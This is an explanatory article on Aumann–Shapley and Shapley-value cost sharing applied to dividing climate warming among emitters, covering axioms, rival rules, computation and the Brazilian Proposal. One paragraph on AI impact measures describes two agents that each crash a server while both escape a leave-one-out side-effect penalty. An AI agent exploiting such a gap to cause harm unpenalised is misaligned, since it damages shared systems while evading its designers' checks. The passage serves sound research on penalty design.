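# Aumann–Shapley cost sharing and the attribution of emissions among polluters as a precedent for AI impact accounting

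## Why the effects of separate polluters do not add up

Cost sharing is the branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of something several parties use, such as a dam, a runway or a telephone network. Pollution poses the same problem, except that the thing to be divided is harm. Working out how much global warming came from Ireland, for example, means dividing a total that many countries produced together. Because the effects of separate polluters do not add up, measurement alone cannot determine each one's share, and the division also requires a rule. One well-studied option is the Aumann–Shapley rule, which assigns to each unit contributed the average effect of one small extra unit as all contributions grow in proportion from zero to their actual size. Climate researchers have mostly used simpler rules, and the Aumann–Shapley formula appears mainly in work on narrower pollution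 problems.

The actors are the parties who get a share, and an actor's contribution is the amount it adds, for example in tonnes of methane. The response function gives the total effect (warming, damage, cost) for any combination of contributions, including combinations that never happened. The baseline is the state without the contributions, from which the effect is measured. Economists use the same concepts under other names. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, starts from a joint cost function $c(S)$, the least cost of serving a group $S$ of customers, with a cost of zero for serving nobody.

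One of Young's examples is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the US agency that planned dams in the 1930s for navigation, flood control and power. A system for navigation alone would have cost $163.5 million, one for flood control $140.8 million and one for power $250.1 million, for a total of $554.4 million. A single system for all three came to $412.6 million. The TVA could price a separate system for each purpose, but nobody can observe an atmosphere that only Ireland has polluted, so climate researchers have to get the response function from a model.

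### Where the climate chain bends

In 2001 fourteen scientists met in Bonn to review Brazil's proposal that industrialised countries share out emission cuts according to the warming each had caused. *Scientific and Methodological Aspects of the Proposal by Brazil* (UNFCCC, 2001), the UN climate convention secretariat's account of the meeting, describes the chain of causes that any such calculation has to follow. Emissions change the concentration of gases in the air, which changes the radiative forcing, the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. Forcing changes the global average temperature after a delay, and temperature affects sea level, rainfall and damage. The effects of separate polluters add up along the whole chain only if every step is linear, or if the nonlinearities happen to cancel.

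The clearest bend is the step from concentration to forcing. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation in particular bands of wavelength, and as a band saturates, each further molecule has less radiation left to absorb. To a good approximation, the forcing from carbon dioxide follows a logarithm and the forcing from methane a square root:

$$\Delta F_{\mathrm{CO_2}} \approx \alpha \,\ln\frac{C}{C_0}, \qquad \Delta F_{\mathrm{CH_4}} \approx \beta\left(\sqrt{M}-\sqrt{M_0}\right)$$

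Here $C$ and $M$ are the present concentrations of the two gases, $C_0$ and $M_0$ are those of 1750, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary only slowly. The measurements in NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026), a yearly series from the US atmospheric agency, put CO2 at 425.6 parts per million in 2025, against 278.3 in 1750. At that level an extra part per million adds about a third less forcing than it would have added in 1750. Methane has flattened more. According to Wheatley (2025), in *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*, an extra unit of it trapped 55% more heat in 1850, when the air held about 42% of today's methane. (Wheatley calls the square-root curve convex. In the usual mathematical sense a curve that flattens is concave.)

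The effect of one emitter's gas depends on how much gas everyone else has put into the atmosphere. In UNFCCC's *Scientific and Methodological Assessment of Contributions to Climate Change* (2002), a second expert meeting concluded that the effects of separate regions, taken one at a time, do not sum to the effect of all of them together. The effect of one gas also depends on the amounts of other gases. Methane and nitrous oxide absorb in overlapping bands, so NOAA's full formula for methane includes the concentration of nitrous oxide. Carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides alter the supply of the hydroxyl radicals that remove methane from the air, which changes how long methane lasts.

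Some of the relationships between emissions and warming are nearly linear. Smith, Nicholls and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material*, use a linear formula for the forcing from halogenated gases such as the CFCs, whose concentrations are tiny. For CO2, two nonlinear effects roughly cancel. Its forcing rises more slowly as its concentration increases, but the oceans also take up less heat and less CO2 as the world warms, which offsets this. Warming from CO2 is therefore about proportional to cumulative emissions, according to *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020), so countries' shares of CO2 warming very nearly add up. Wheatley points out that this simplification does not work for methane and nitrous oxide.

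The last link is from temperature to damage, and damage probably grows faster than temperature. The Bonn experts expected this, and it fits the flood projections in *AR6 WGII SPM*, the summary on climate impacts from the UN's scientific panel, the IPCC. Without adaptation, direct flood damage is projected to be 1.4 to 2 times as high at 2°C of warming as at 1.5°C, and 2.5 to 3.9 times as high at 3°C. If damage were proportional to warming, it would be 1.33 and 2 times as high. The evidence is less clear for economic damage as a whole. The IPCC has high confidence that estimates generally rise non-linearly with warming, but in some of the estimates it assessed, damage grows more slowly than temperature.

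### Two emitters and a square root

Suppose the effect is nonlinear, equal to the square root of total emissions. If emitter A contributes 9 units and emitter B contributes 16, together they cause an effect of $\sqrt{25} = 5$.

One way to find A's share is to remove A and see how much the effect falls. Without A the effect is $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so A's leave-one-out share is $5 - 4 = 1$. Without B it is $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so B's is 2. These shares sum to 3, which leaves 2 of the 5 units of effect unassigned. Another way is to calculate the effect each polluter would have had alone. These stand-alone shares are 3 for A and 4 for B, and they sum to 7, which is 2 more than the actual effect.

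| | Contribution | Leave-one-out share | Stand-alone share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitter A | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Emitter B | 16 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 25 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Leave-one-out shares come out low here because removing A moves B's 16 units of gas to the steep early part of the curve. There they have a larger effect than they did alongside A's emissions, which offsets part of the reduction from removing A. Stand-alone shares come out high because both emitters get credit for the steep part, so it is counted twice. Wheatley regards the two methods as about equally plausible and neither as satisfactory, although leave-one-out is far more common in studies of countries' contributions to warming.

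On a curve that bends upward, the errors are reversed, and leave-one-out shares add up to too much while stand-alone shares add up to too little. If the effect were the square of the total, with contributions of 1 and 2, the whole would be 9, the leave-one-out shares 5 and 8, and the stand-alone shares 1 and 4. Opposite bends can also cancel, as they nearly do for CO2. Suppose the 5 units in the first example are warming, and damage is the square of warming. Damage is then 25, and both methods assign 9 to A and 16 to B, so the shares add up for damage even though they don't for warming.

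The gap also depends on the baseline. Suppose 144 units, attributed to no one, are already in the air when A and B add their 25. Their joint effect is now $\sqrt{169} - \sqrt{144} = 1$, a fifth of what it was before. The leave-one-out shares are about 0.35 and 0.63, which nearly sum to 1 because the curve is almost straight over so short a stretch. The gap between the summed shares and the joint effect is a problem mainly when the actors in the account have together moved the system far from its baseline. This is true of methane, whose concentration NOAA puts at more than 2.5 times its 1750 level.

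### The Shapley value

The last column of the table shows the Shapley value, a compromise that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. In Young's explanation, the participants sign up one at a time, in random order, and each pays the cost that their arrival adds. That amount depends on when they arrive, so a participant's Shapley value is the average of what they would pay over all possible orders.

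With two emitters there are only two orders. If A comes first it adds 3, and if it comes second it adds 1, so its Shapley value is 2. B adds 4 or 2, which averages to 3. For any number of actors $n$, the share of actor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all actors, $v(S)$ is the response function with only the actors in $S$ contributing, and $|S|$ is their number. The bracket is what $i$ adds on joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly this group is already there when $i$ arrives. Its members can have come in $|S|!$ different orders, the actors still to come can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, and there are $n!$ orders altogether.

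The TVA costs illustrate how the weights work. Navigation comes first in two of the six possible orders, adding $163.5 million, and last in another two, adding $45.2 million. In the remaining two it comes second, adding $160.8 million after flood control and $128.7 million after power. With weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, navigation's share is about $117.8 million. The same calculation gives flood control $100.8 million and power $194.0 million, and the three shares sum to exactly $412.6 million. The added costs in any single order sum to the full total, so their averages do too. This property, that the shares sum to the total effect, is called completeness.

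The orders are used only for the calculation and don't represent who industrialised first. Treating them all as equally likely is a disputable choice. In the two-emitter example, the leave-one-out shares leave 2 units unassigned, and the Shapley value gives A and B one each. B might well accept that, but A could object that B emitted nearly twice as much and should take more of the remainder.

Young raises a different difficulty, that participants may not consent to their shares. In a variant of the TVA case where cost overruns bring the full system to $515 million, the Shapley value charges navigation and power a combined $380.1 million. They could have built their own system for $378.8 million, so they would have reason to leave. This can't happen if each participant adds less cost the larger the group it joins, a condition that emitters on a flattening curve like the square root also meet.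 On a curve that bends upward, it normally happens, because every emitter's Shapley value exceeds its stand-alone share.

### What an actor caused, what it is to blame for, what it should pay

Even if everyone accepts that A caused 2 of the 5 units, they can still disagree about whether A is to blame for those units or should pay for them. Wheatley proposes the Shapley value only as a measure of causal contribution and leaves responsibility to further moral judgement. In Wheatley's view, causal contribution and responsibility coincide only for someone who judges acts purely by their consequences, or under strict liability, where a party is liable for harm whether or not it was at fault.

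Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, note that many legal systems do not hold a party accountable for harm it did not know it was causing. Exxon's scientists were warning its executives about global warming by 1977 at the latest. For countries, Burke and colleagues count emissions from 1990, just after the IPCC was founded, and offer 1980 as an alternative. Either start date excludes a tonne of CO2 emitted in 1950, even though it still warms the planet.

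Setting payments requires further decisions. Burke and colleagues add interest to past damage until the emitter pays, partly because emitters would otherwise gain by delaying. A higher interest rate therefore raises the bill for past damage but lowers the bill for future damage. Someone also has to decide whether the country that produced the goods or the country that consumed them should pay, and whether a country that gained from warming owes anything back. The causal account doesn't determine whether B should pay for 3 units or all 5 if A is excused because it emitted in ignorance.

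Even the causal share is partly a convention. In the example, the response function gives an effect of 0 with no emitters, 3 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 5 with both. These numbers are the same for every method in the table, but the methods give A different shares. Wheatley accepts this, arguing that dividing up warming is not purely a question for physical science and that the best available option is a method reasonable parties would agree to.

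AI researchers meet the same problem when they try to keep an AI agent from doing collateral damage. One of their tools is a side-effect penalty, or impact measure, which reduces the agent's reward for changes it causes beyond its task. If the agent is alone in its environment, the designer can compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. In a shared environment, that comparison gives the agent's leave-one-out share, which has the same defect. Suppose two agents each send a server enough requests to crash it on their own. The server would still crash without either one of them, so both leave-one-out shares are zero and neither agent is penalized. Stand-alone shares assign the whole outage to each agent, and the Shapley value assigns half to each.

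## The Aumann–Shapley rule and its properties

The Shapley value counts each emitter as one player, however much it emits, which is why A could object to its share in the two-emitter example. The Aumann–Shapley rule meets that objection by treating every small unit of emissions as a player with its own Shapley value. An emitter's share is the sum of its units' values.

### From whole emitters to tiny units

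The change matters even more when contributions interact. Suppose two actors, X and Y, release pollutants that react together, and the effect is $C(x,y) = xy^2$. With $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the total effect is 12. Neither pollutant has any effect alone, so whichever is added second adds all 12, and each actor's Shapley value is 6.

Now cut Y's contribution into $m$ equal pieces and let each piece join separately, in random order. X's Shapley value becomes $4 + 2/m$. That is 6 for one piece, 5 for two and 4.1 for twenty, and it approaches 4 as the pieces shrink, which leaves 8 for Y. (Cutting up X's contribution as well makes no difference here, because the effect is proportional to $x$.)

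For a smooth response function there is a quick way to find this limit. When very many tiny units arrive in random order, the crowd already present is a random sample of all the units, and a large random sample has nearly the same make-up as the whole. So by the time a fraction $t$ of all units has arrived, almost exactly a fraction $t$ of each actor's units has arrived. The next unit from actor $i$ adds its marginal effect at that point, meaning the effect of one small extra unit given everything already contributed. The unit is equally likely to arrive at any $t$ between 0 and 1, so its Shapley value is the average of that marginal effect over all $t$. Actor $i$ has $x_i$ such units, and its share is

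$$\phi_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(t x_1, \dots, t x_n)\, dt$$

The integral is a price per unit, which economists call the Aumann–Shapley price. In the example, the marginal effect of X's pollutant at stage $t$ is $(2t)^2 = 4t^2$, which averages $4/3$, so X's share for three units is 4. For Y's pollutant it is $2 \cdot 3t \cdot 2t = 12t^2$, which averages 4, so Y's share for two units is 8. Y's share is larger because 1% more $y$ raises the effect by about 2%, compared with 1% for $x$.

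Completeness follows from the chain rule. As all contributions grow together, the total effect at stage $t$ is $C(tx)$, and it grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, C(tx) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(tx)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $C(x) - C(0)$ on the left and the sum of the shares on the right. With no contributions the system is at its baseline, so $C(0) = 0$ and the shares sum to $C(x)$.

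If the effect depends only on the total $X = \sum_i x_i$, so that $C(x) = g(X)$, all units have the same marginal effect at every stage. They must then have the same price, and since the shares sum to $g(X)$, that price is the average $g(X)/X$. Each actor's share is

$$\phi_i = \frac{x_i}{X}\, g(X)$$

This is the proportional share, the total effect multiplied by the actor's fraction of the total contribution. In the two-emitter example, 25 units of gas cause an effect of 5, so each unit accounts for 0.2, and the shares are 1.8 for A and 3.2 for B, compared with 2 and 3 under the Shapley value. The two rules agree for any quadratic response function, such as the square of the total, where contributions of 1 and 2 get shares of 3 and 6 under both.

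Plain proportional sharing needs a common unit, which may not exist when contributions differ in kind. For $xy^2$, it would give X three fifths of the effect and Y two fifths, but measuring X's pollutant in kilograms instead of tonnes would change the split. The Aumann–Shapley shares are 4 and 8 in any units.

### Cornell's telephone bill

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the underlying theory in 1974 in *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. A non-atomic game has a continuum of players, each too small to matter individually. Billera, Heath and Raanan, all at Cornell University, were the first to use the theory to set prices, in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978). The university bought telephone services in bulk, and they wanted rates that would charge its many small users fairly and cover the whole bill. They treated the problem as a non-atomic game, used its value as the rates, and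 presented computational methods and results for an actual case. Cornell then adopted the rates for its internal billing.

The players in such a game are tiny amounts of service, and users enter only when their consumption is added up. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain the idea with a heap of several types of corn. Any part of the heap is a coalition, and its worth is the cost of producing that part alone. The theory assigns each part its contribution to the cost of the whole heap, and the price of each type of corn is the contribution of one unit of it.

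### Five axioms

The Aumann–Shapley rule came from a theorem about games with infinitely many players, which is not an obvious reason to use it to bill Cornell's users. In 1982, Louis Billera and David Heath, and independently Leonard Mirman and Yair Tauman, justified the rule without the game by listing properties, or axioms, that a set of prices ought to have. *The Aumann-Shapley prices*, a 1988 survey, describes their work as a translation of Aumann and Shapley's own axioms into purely economic terms. The table gives Mirman and Tauman's version, where $P_i(C,x)$ is the price of one unit of good $i$ when the cost function is $C$ and the quantities are $x$.

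| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing | The charges sum to the total cost | $\sum_i x_i P_i(C,x) = C(x)$ |
| Additivity | If the cost is the sum of two components, so are the prices | $P(C+D,x) = P(C,x) + P(D,x)$ |
| Positivity | If extra output never lowers the cost, no price is negative | $C$ nondecreasing up to $x$ implies $P(C,x) \ge 0$ |
| Consistency | Goods with the same effect on cost have the same price | $C(x) = G(\sum_j x_j)$ implies $P_i(C,x) = P(G, \sum_j x_j)$ |
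| Rescaling | A change of units changes the price to match | $D(x) = C(\lambda_1 x_1, \dots, \lambda_n x_n)$ implies $P_i(D,x) = \lambda_i P_i(C, (\lambda_1 x_1, \dots, \lambda_n x_n))$ |

The cost-sharing axiom is the same property as completeness. Samet and Tauman (1982) illustrate consistency in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* with a factory that makes red cars and blue cars. If the colour doesn't affect the cost, it shouldn't affect the price. The same reasoning would give a tonne of methane the same price whichever country released it, provided it had the same effect. Additivity lets an accountant price labour and raw materials separately and add the results.

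The theorem is that for cost functions with continuous slopes and no cost at zero output, exactly one set of prices satisfies all five axioms, and it is the Aumann–Shapley prices. (The square root just misses the condition, because its slope is infinite at zero, but the integral still has a finite value.)

Samet and Tauman's proof shows what each axiom contributes. For a single good, additivity, positivity and rescaling force the price to be a weighted sum of the marginal costs between zero and the quantity produced, and cost sharing makes the weights equal. Consistency extends this to several goods whose cost depends on their total, and rescaling extends it further to weighted totals such as $2x + 3y$. Any polynomial is a combination of powers of such totals; for example, $xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right]$. Additivity therefore fixes the prices for every polynomial. Polynomials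 can closely approximate any smooth cost function and its slopes, and positivity guarantees that the prices are then close too.

The condition that zero output costs nothing is essential. Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, consider one unit each of two goods with cost $x_1 + x_2 + K$, where $K$ is a fixed cost. Consistency requires the two prices to be equal. But an accountant could also split the cost into $x_1$ and $x_2 + K$, and additivity would then put the entire fixed cost on the second good. Mirman and colleagues keep consistency and weaken additivity, so each good carries the fixed cost in proportion to its Aumann–Shapley price for the variable cost. An environmental effect that appeared in full with the first gram of a pollutant would raise the same difficulty.

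Kinks in the cost function are a second problem. Suppose two towns draw water through one pipe at different hours, so that the pipe needs only the capacity of the larger user, and the cost is $\max(x_1, x_2)$. If both draw exactly 1 unit, the path from zero use to full use runs along the kink, where the slopes don't exist, so the formula is undefined. Samet and colleagues use this function as their example of the failure. If one town draws 1.01 units and the other 1.00, the formula assigns the entire cost to the first town. A symmetry rule could split the cost in half when use is equal, but the shares would still jump when one town draws slightly more.

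### Why not charge the marginal effect?

Economists more often recommend charging each unit its marginal cost at the quantity actually produced. Samet and Tauman found that this rule meets every axiom in the table except cost sharing. More generally, the prices that satisfy the other four axioms are exactly those of the form

$$P_i(C,x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(tx)\, d\mu(t)$$

where $\mu$ is any set of nonnegative weights on the stages between 0 and 1. Marginal-cost pricing puts all the weight on the final stage, $t = 1$, and the Aumann–Shapley prices spread it evenly. If the prices must cover the total cost whatever the cost function, even weights are the only possibility. Samet and Tauman also reached marginal-cost prices from a stronger version of positivity. It requires nonnegative prices whenever the cost is nondecreasing near the actual quantities, whatever it did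 on the way there, and only marginal cost, or a fixed multiple of it, passes.

In the two-emitter example, the marginal effect at 25 units is 0.1 per unit, so assigning each emitter 0.1 per unit emitted would account for only 2.5 of the 5 units of effect. If the effect were instead the square of the total, contributions of 1 and 2 would produce an effect of 9, but the marginal effect would be 6 per unit and the assigned shares would add up to 18. Marginal effects are the right figures for deciding whether to emit one more tonne, but shares based on them can add up to half or twice an effect that has already happened.

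A shipping example from Samet and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Two depots each hold 20 units, and two destinations each need 20.

| Cost per unit | To destination 1 | To destination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From depot 1 | 10 | 15 |
| From depot 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The cheapest plan supplies destination 2 from depot 1, for 300, and destination 1 from depot 2, for 20,000. Billing each destination for its own shipment would charge destination 1 far more, although it is cheaper to reach than destination 2 from either depot. Its shipment is expensive only because depot 1, the cheap one, supplies destination 2. Marginal-cost prices are 1,000 and 1,005 per unit, which would collect 40,100 when the total cost is 20,300.

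The Aumann–Shapley prices are the average marginal costs as both deliveries grow together from zero to their full amounts. Depot 1 can supply everything for the first half of this increase, and the marginal costs are 10 and 15. After that, every extra unit forces a shipment from depot 2, and the marginal costs rise to 1,000 and 1,005. The prices are therefore 505 and 510, so the destinations pay 10,100 and 10,200, for a total of 20,300.

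Ramsey pricing is economists' standard remedy when marginal prices do not recover the full cost. It adds a larger percentage mark-up for customers whose demand responds less to price. Young quotes W. Arthur Lewis's principle that "those who cannot escape must make the largest contribution to indivisible cost", but doubts that this is fair. For pollution, it would mean charging the most to whoever finds it hardest to cut emissions. Aumann–Shapley prices, by contrast, depend only on the response function and the contributions.

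### Merging and splitting

Suppose emitter B reports its 16 units as coming from two actors with 8 each. Emissions are unchanged, but A's Shapley value falls from 2 to about 1.76, the average of the 3 it adds if it comes first, about 1.29 if it comes between the two halves of B, and 1 if it comes last. B's combined share rises from 3 to 3.24. If B split into ever smaller parts while A stayed whole, A's Shapley value would fall towards 1.42. A's Aumann–Shapley share is 1.8 however B is split, because the rule already divides both emitters' emissions into units.

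On this curve B loses by splitting, so two emitters of 8 units would gain by merging. On other curves, an emitter gains by splitting. If the effect is the total raised to the power 1.5, an emitter of 2 units alongside an emitter of 1 unit has a Shapley value of 3.51 as one actor and a combined 3.46 as two. The difference is small, but the boundaries between actors in a pollution account are easy to change. A company can create subsidiaries, and the European Union can appear as one actor or as 27.

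Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, actors cannot change their joint share by combining or dividing themselves. This property, called no merging or splitting, nearly defines the rule. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, considers goods that come in whole units, treats each unit as a player, and charges each agent the sum of its units' Shapley values. This is the Aumann–Shapley construction before taking the limit of ever-smaller units. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* proves that this is the only method that satisfies additivity, no merging or splitting, and the dummy property, under which agents whose units never affect the cost pay nothing.

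The protection covers only changes in who owns the units. If X and Y merged in the $xy^2$ example, their joint share would still be 12, but someone would have to decide how to treat a firm that releases two pollutants. The units still have separate prices of $4/3$ and 4, so the natural answer is to charge the firm for each pollutant at that pollutant's price.

### When contributing more costs less

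Young (1985) characterised the rule by the incentives it gives to the managers of a firm's divisions. If each manager's bonus depends on the costs assigned to their division, the firm wants a method that never assigns a manager higher costs for making production cheaper. Young's condition, strong monotonicity, applies to any two cost functions $F$ and $G$ at the same output. If an extra unit of product $i$ costs at least as much under $F$ as under $G$, at every level of output, then the price of $i$ must be at least as high under $F$. The Aumann–Shapley price meets this condition because it is an average of those marginal costs. Young proved that it is the only method that satisfies strong monotonicity, covers the total cost and treats products symmetrically.

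Some other cost-sharing methods can lower one party's bill when the total cost rises. Engineers have long divided the cost of reservoirs by the separable costs remaining benefits method, which charges each purpose what it adds to the cost of the full project and then divides the remainder. In Young's variant of the Tennessee Valley case, a further overrun of $3 million would have reduced the bill for power by $169,000 under this method.

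Strong monotonicity compares different cost functions for fixed quantities. A polluter is more likely to ask what happens to its share if it emits more while the response function stays the same. The main weakness of the Aumann–Shapley rule is that it lacks demand monotonicity, the property that an actor who contributes more is never charged less.

Take $C(x,y) = xy/(x+y)$, an effect that needs two ingredients and that the scarcer one limits. Doubling both ingredients doubles the effect, so the marginal effect of each is the same at every stage as they grow together. For X it is $y^2/(x+y)^2$, and X's share is

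$$\phi_X = \frac{x\,y^2}{(x+y)^2}$$

Suppose Y contributes 1 unit. If X also contributes 1 unit, the total effect is 0.5 and each has a share of 0.25. If X instead contributes 3 units, the total effect rises to 0.75, but X's share falls by a quarter, to $3/16$, or 0.1875. Y's share more than doubles, to 0.5625, even though its contribution is unchanged.

This happens because the rule reprices all of X's units together. When X contributes 3 units to Y's 1, the mixture contains three parts X to one part Y at every stage. An extra unit of X adds little to such a mixture, so the price of each of X's units drops from 0.25 to 0.0625. X's total charge for three units is therefore 0.1875, less than the 0.25 charged for one unit at the old price.

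This can't happen when the effect depends only on the total and never falls as the total grows. An actor's share is then its fraction of the total multiplied by the total effect, and contributing more raises the fraction without lowering the effect. The two-emitter example meets these conditions. The problem can arise when pollutants react with each other, which is also where the rule differs most from simpler ones.

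### The rivals, and what each gives up

One rival to the Aumann–Shapley rule is Shapley–Shubik sharing, which applies the ordinary Shapley value and treats each actor's whole contribution as a single block. Another is serial cost sharing, which Moulin and Shenker proposed in *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992) for $n$ agents who share one technology with decreasing returns, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last. The agent with the smallest demand, $q_1$, pays $1/n$ of what it would cost if everyone demanded $q_1$. The agent with the next smallest demand, $q_2$, pays the same amount plus $1/(n-1)$ of the extra cost of raising every agent except the first from $q_1$ to $q_2$, and so on up to the largest.

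Serial sharing protects small users from increases in larger users' demand. Suppose the cost is the square of total demand and two agents demand 1 and 2 units. The smaller agent pays 2, which is half of what 2 units would cost, and the larger pays the other 7. If the larger agent raises its demand to 10, the smaller still pays 2. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, the smaller agent's bill would rise from 3 to 11, because both agents pay the average cost per unit and the larger agent's demand has raised it. A small emitter would have good reason to prefer the serial rule when each added unit of emissions does more damage than the last.

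YunTong Wang proved that when demands come in whole units, every additive cost sharing method with the dummy property is an average over paths. A path is an order of adding units one at a time, from zero until everyone's demand is complete, and each increase in cost is charged to the agent whose unit caused it. Moulin and Vohra (2003) build on this theorem in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*.

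Shapley–Shubik sharing averages over the paths on which agents complete their demands one after another. The Aumann–Shapley rule averages over all possible orders of the units, which in the limit of tiny units means following the straight line from zero to the actual quantities. The serial rule, in the version Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin developed for several different goods, raises each agent's quantity by the same number of units per step until it reaches that agent's demand. The table applies the three rules to $xy/(x+y)$ with $y = 1$.

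| Rule | X's share, $x=1$ | X's share, $x=3$ | Y's share, $x=1$ | Y's share, $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Serial | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The serial rule looks best here because it charges X alone for the increase X caused, but its result depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we measure X's ingredient in units three times as large, so that X contributes 1 unit instead of 3. The two demands now finish growing at the same moment, and X's serial share falls from 0.5 to 0.1875 with no change in what X did. This may not matter for emissions of a single gas measured in tonnes, but with two pollutants, someone has to justify comparing a tonne of one with a tonne of the other.

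Friedman and Moulin (1995) proved in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* that such trade-offs are unavoidable. They tested additive methods with the dummy property against four further axioms. Two of these are scale invariance, which means that units of measurement do not matter, and demand monotonicity, as defined above. The other two apply when all the goods are interchangeable. They are average-cost pricing, which makes shares proportional, and an upper bound on what any agent can owe.

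| Method | Axioms that characterise it |
|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | Scale invariance, average-cost pricing |
| Random-order methods, including Shapley–Shubik | Scale invariance, demand monotonicity |
| Serial | Demand monotonicity, upper bound |

No other combination of the four is possible. No additive method with the dummy property can charge interchangeable tonnes equally and also guarantee that contributing more never lowers a contributor's charge, so another formula of the same kind could not repair this weakness of the Aumann–Shapley rule. Shapley–Shubik sharing avoids the weakness but gives up proportional shares for identical units, and with them the protection against splitting. The serial rule gives up both proportional shares and independence from units. In return, it satisfies a stronger form of demand monotonicity, under which a group of agents who all raise their demands can't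 all end up paying less. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) makes this property the key axiom for the serial rule.

One option is to drop the dummy property. Plain proportional sharing is additive and demand monotonic, and it charges identical units equally, but it also charges people for units that add no cost. Moulin and Vohra point out that society often accepts this. Post offices, for example, charge the same for rural and urban letters, although rural delivery costs more. Charging an actor for harmless emissions is harder to defend when the purpose is to record who caused what.

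### Computing the shares, and a use in machine learning

When the response function is a computer model, there is usually no formula to integrate. The practical method is to scale all contributions to a series of levels between zero and their actual size, find the marginal effects at each level, and average them. With $m$ equal steps and the midpoint of each step,

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{x_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\!\left(\frac{k - \tfrac{1}{2}}{m}\, x\right)$$

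Ten steps give shares of 3.99 and 7.98 in the $xy^2$ example, very close to the exact 4 and 8. They are less accurate for the two emitters, giving 1.63 and 2.89 instead of 1.8 and 3.2, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero and ten steps are too coarse there. The analyst can check both results using completeness, which requires the exact shares to sum to the true total. The approximate shares sum to 11.97 instead of 12 in the first case and 4.52 instead of 5 in the second, which shows that the second calculation needs more steps, or smaller ones near zero.

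The amount of computation grows slowly with the number of actors. If the analyst estimates each actor's marginal effect by rerunning the model with a slightly larger contribution from that actor, $n$ actors and $m$ steps require $m(n+1)$ runs. For 200 countries and 20 steps, that is 4,020 runs. Computing an exact Shapley value with the general formula requires the effect of every possible group, and 200 countries form about $10^{60}$ groups. Many modern models can also compute all the marginal effects at one level in a single pass, so the number of actors hardly affects the amount of computation.

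Neural networks are models of that kind. In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's output by dividing it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Their formula is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

where $F$ is the network's output, $x$ is the actual input and $x'$ is a baseline input, for example an all-black image. With a baseline of zero it is exactly the Aumann–Shapley formula, with pixels in place of polluters and the network in place of the response function. The shares sum to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline.

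A network's output can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so some shares may be negative. The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an all-black image, a black pixel has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and gets no share, even if the network recognised the animal in the photograph by its black stripes. The same pixels could receive most of the credit if the baseline were all white.

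## Deciding what is counted: actors, gases, dates and indicators

Any rule for dividing an effect needs a list of actors, each actor's contribution and a definition of the effect. For warming, governments and scientists have argued over all three since Brazil's 1997 proposal.

### The Brazilian Proposal

The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol had to divide emission cuts among the industrialised countries, called Annex I countries after a list in the UN climate convention. Brazil objected to one option, the same percentage cut for all, in its submission to the UNFCCC (1997), because it penalises countries with low emissions, for which further cuts cost more once their energy systems are fairly clean. Brazil wanted total Annex I emissions to fall to 30% below 1990 levels by 2020, with each country's share of the cut proportional to its share of the warming caused by the group. Governments would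 agree on a simple climate model, which calculates global temperature from emissions with a few equations, and use it to work out the warming from CO2, methane and nitrous oxide.

A country that missed its target would have paid into a clean development fund for projects in developing countries. The fund would have supported those countries in proportion to the warming each had caused, presumably because larger emitters had more emissions to cut.

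At Kyoto, governments negotiated a separate target for each industrialised country instead. They replaced the fund with the Clean Development Mechanism, which let industrialised countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing ones. They referred the rest of Brazil's proposal to the convention's scientific advisory body. Governments' objections in Bonn in June 1998 suggest why the formula failed to win support. China backed it, but India Environment Portal's *A Brazilian Proposal* reports that the EU, the US, Switzerland and Australia worried about how to reconstruct historical emissions, about missing data and about indicators that ignored the rate of change. Some of them also had long records of heavy emissions, which gave them reasons to resist besides their concerns about method.

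Brazil's original model assumed that temperature rises in proportion to accumulated radiative forcing. According to the UNFCCC's 2001 review, this holds only for very short periods, and Brazil later corrected the assumption.

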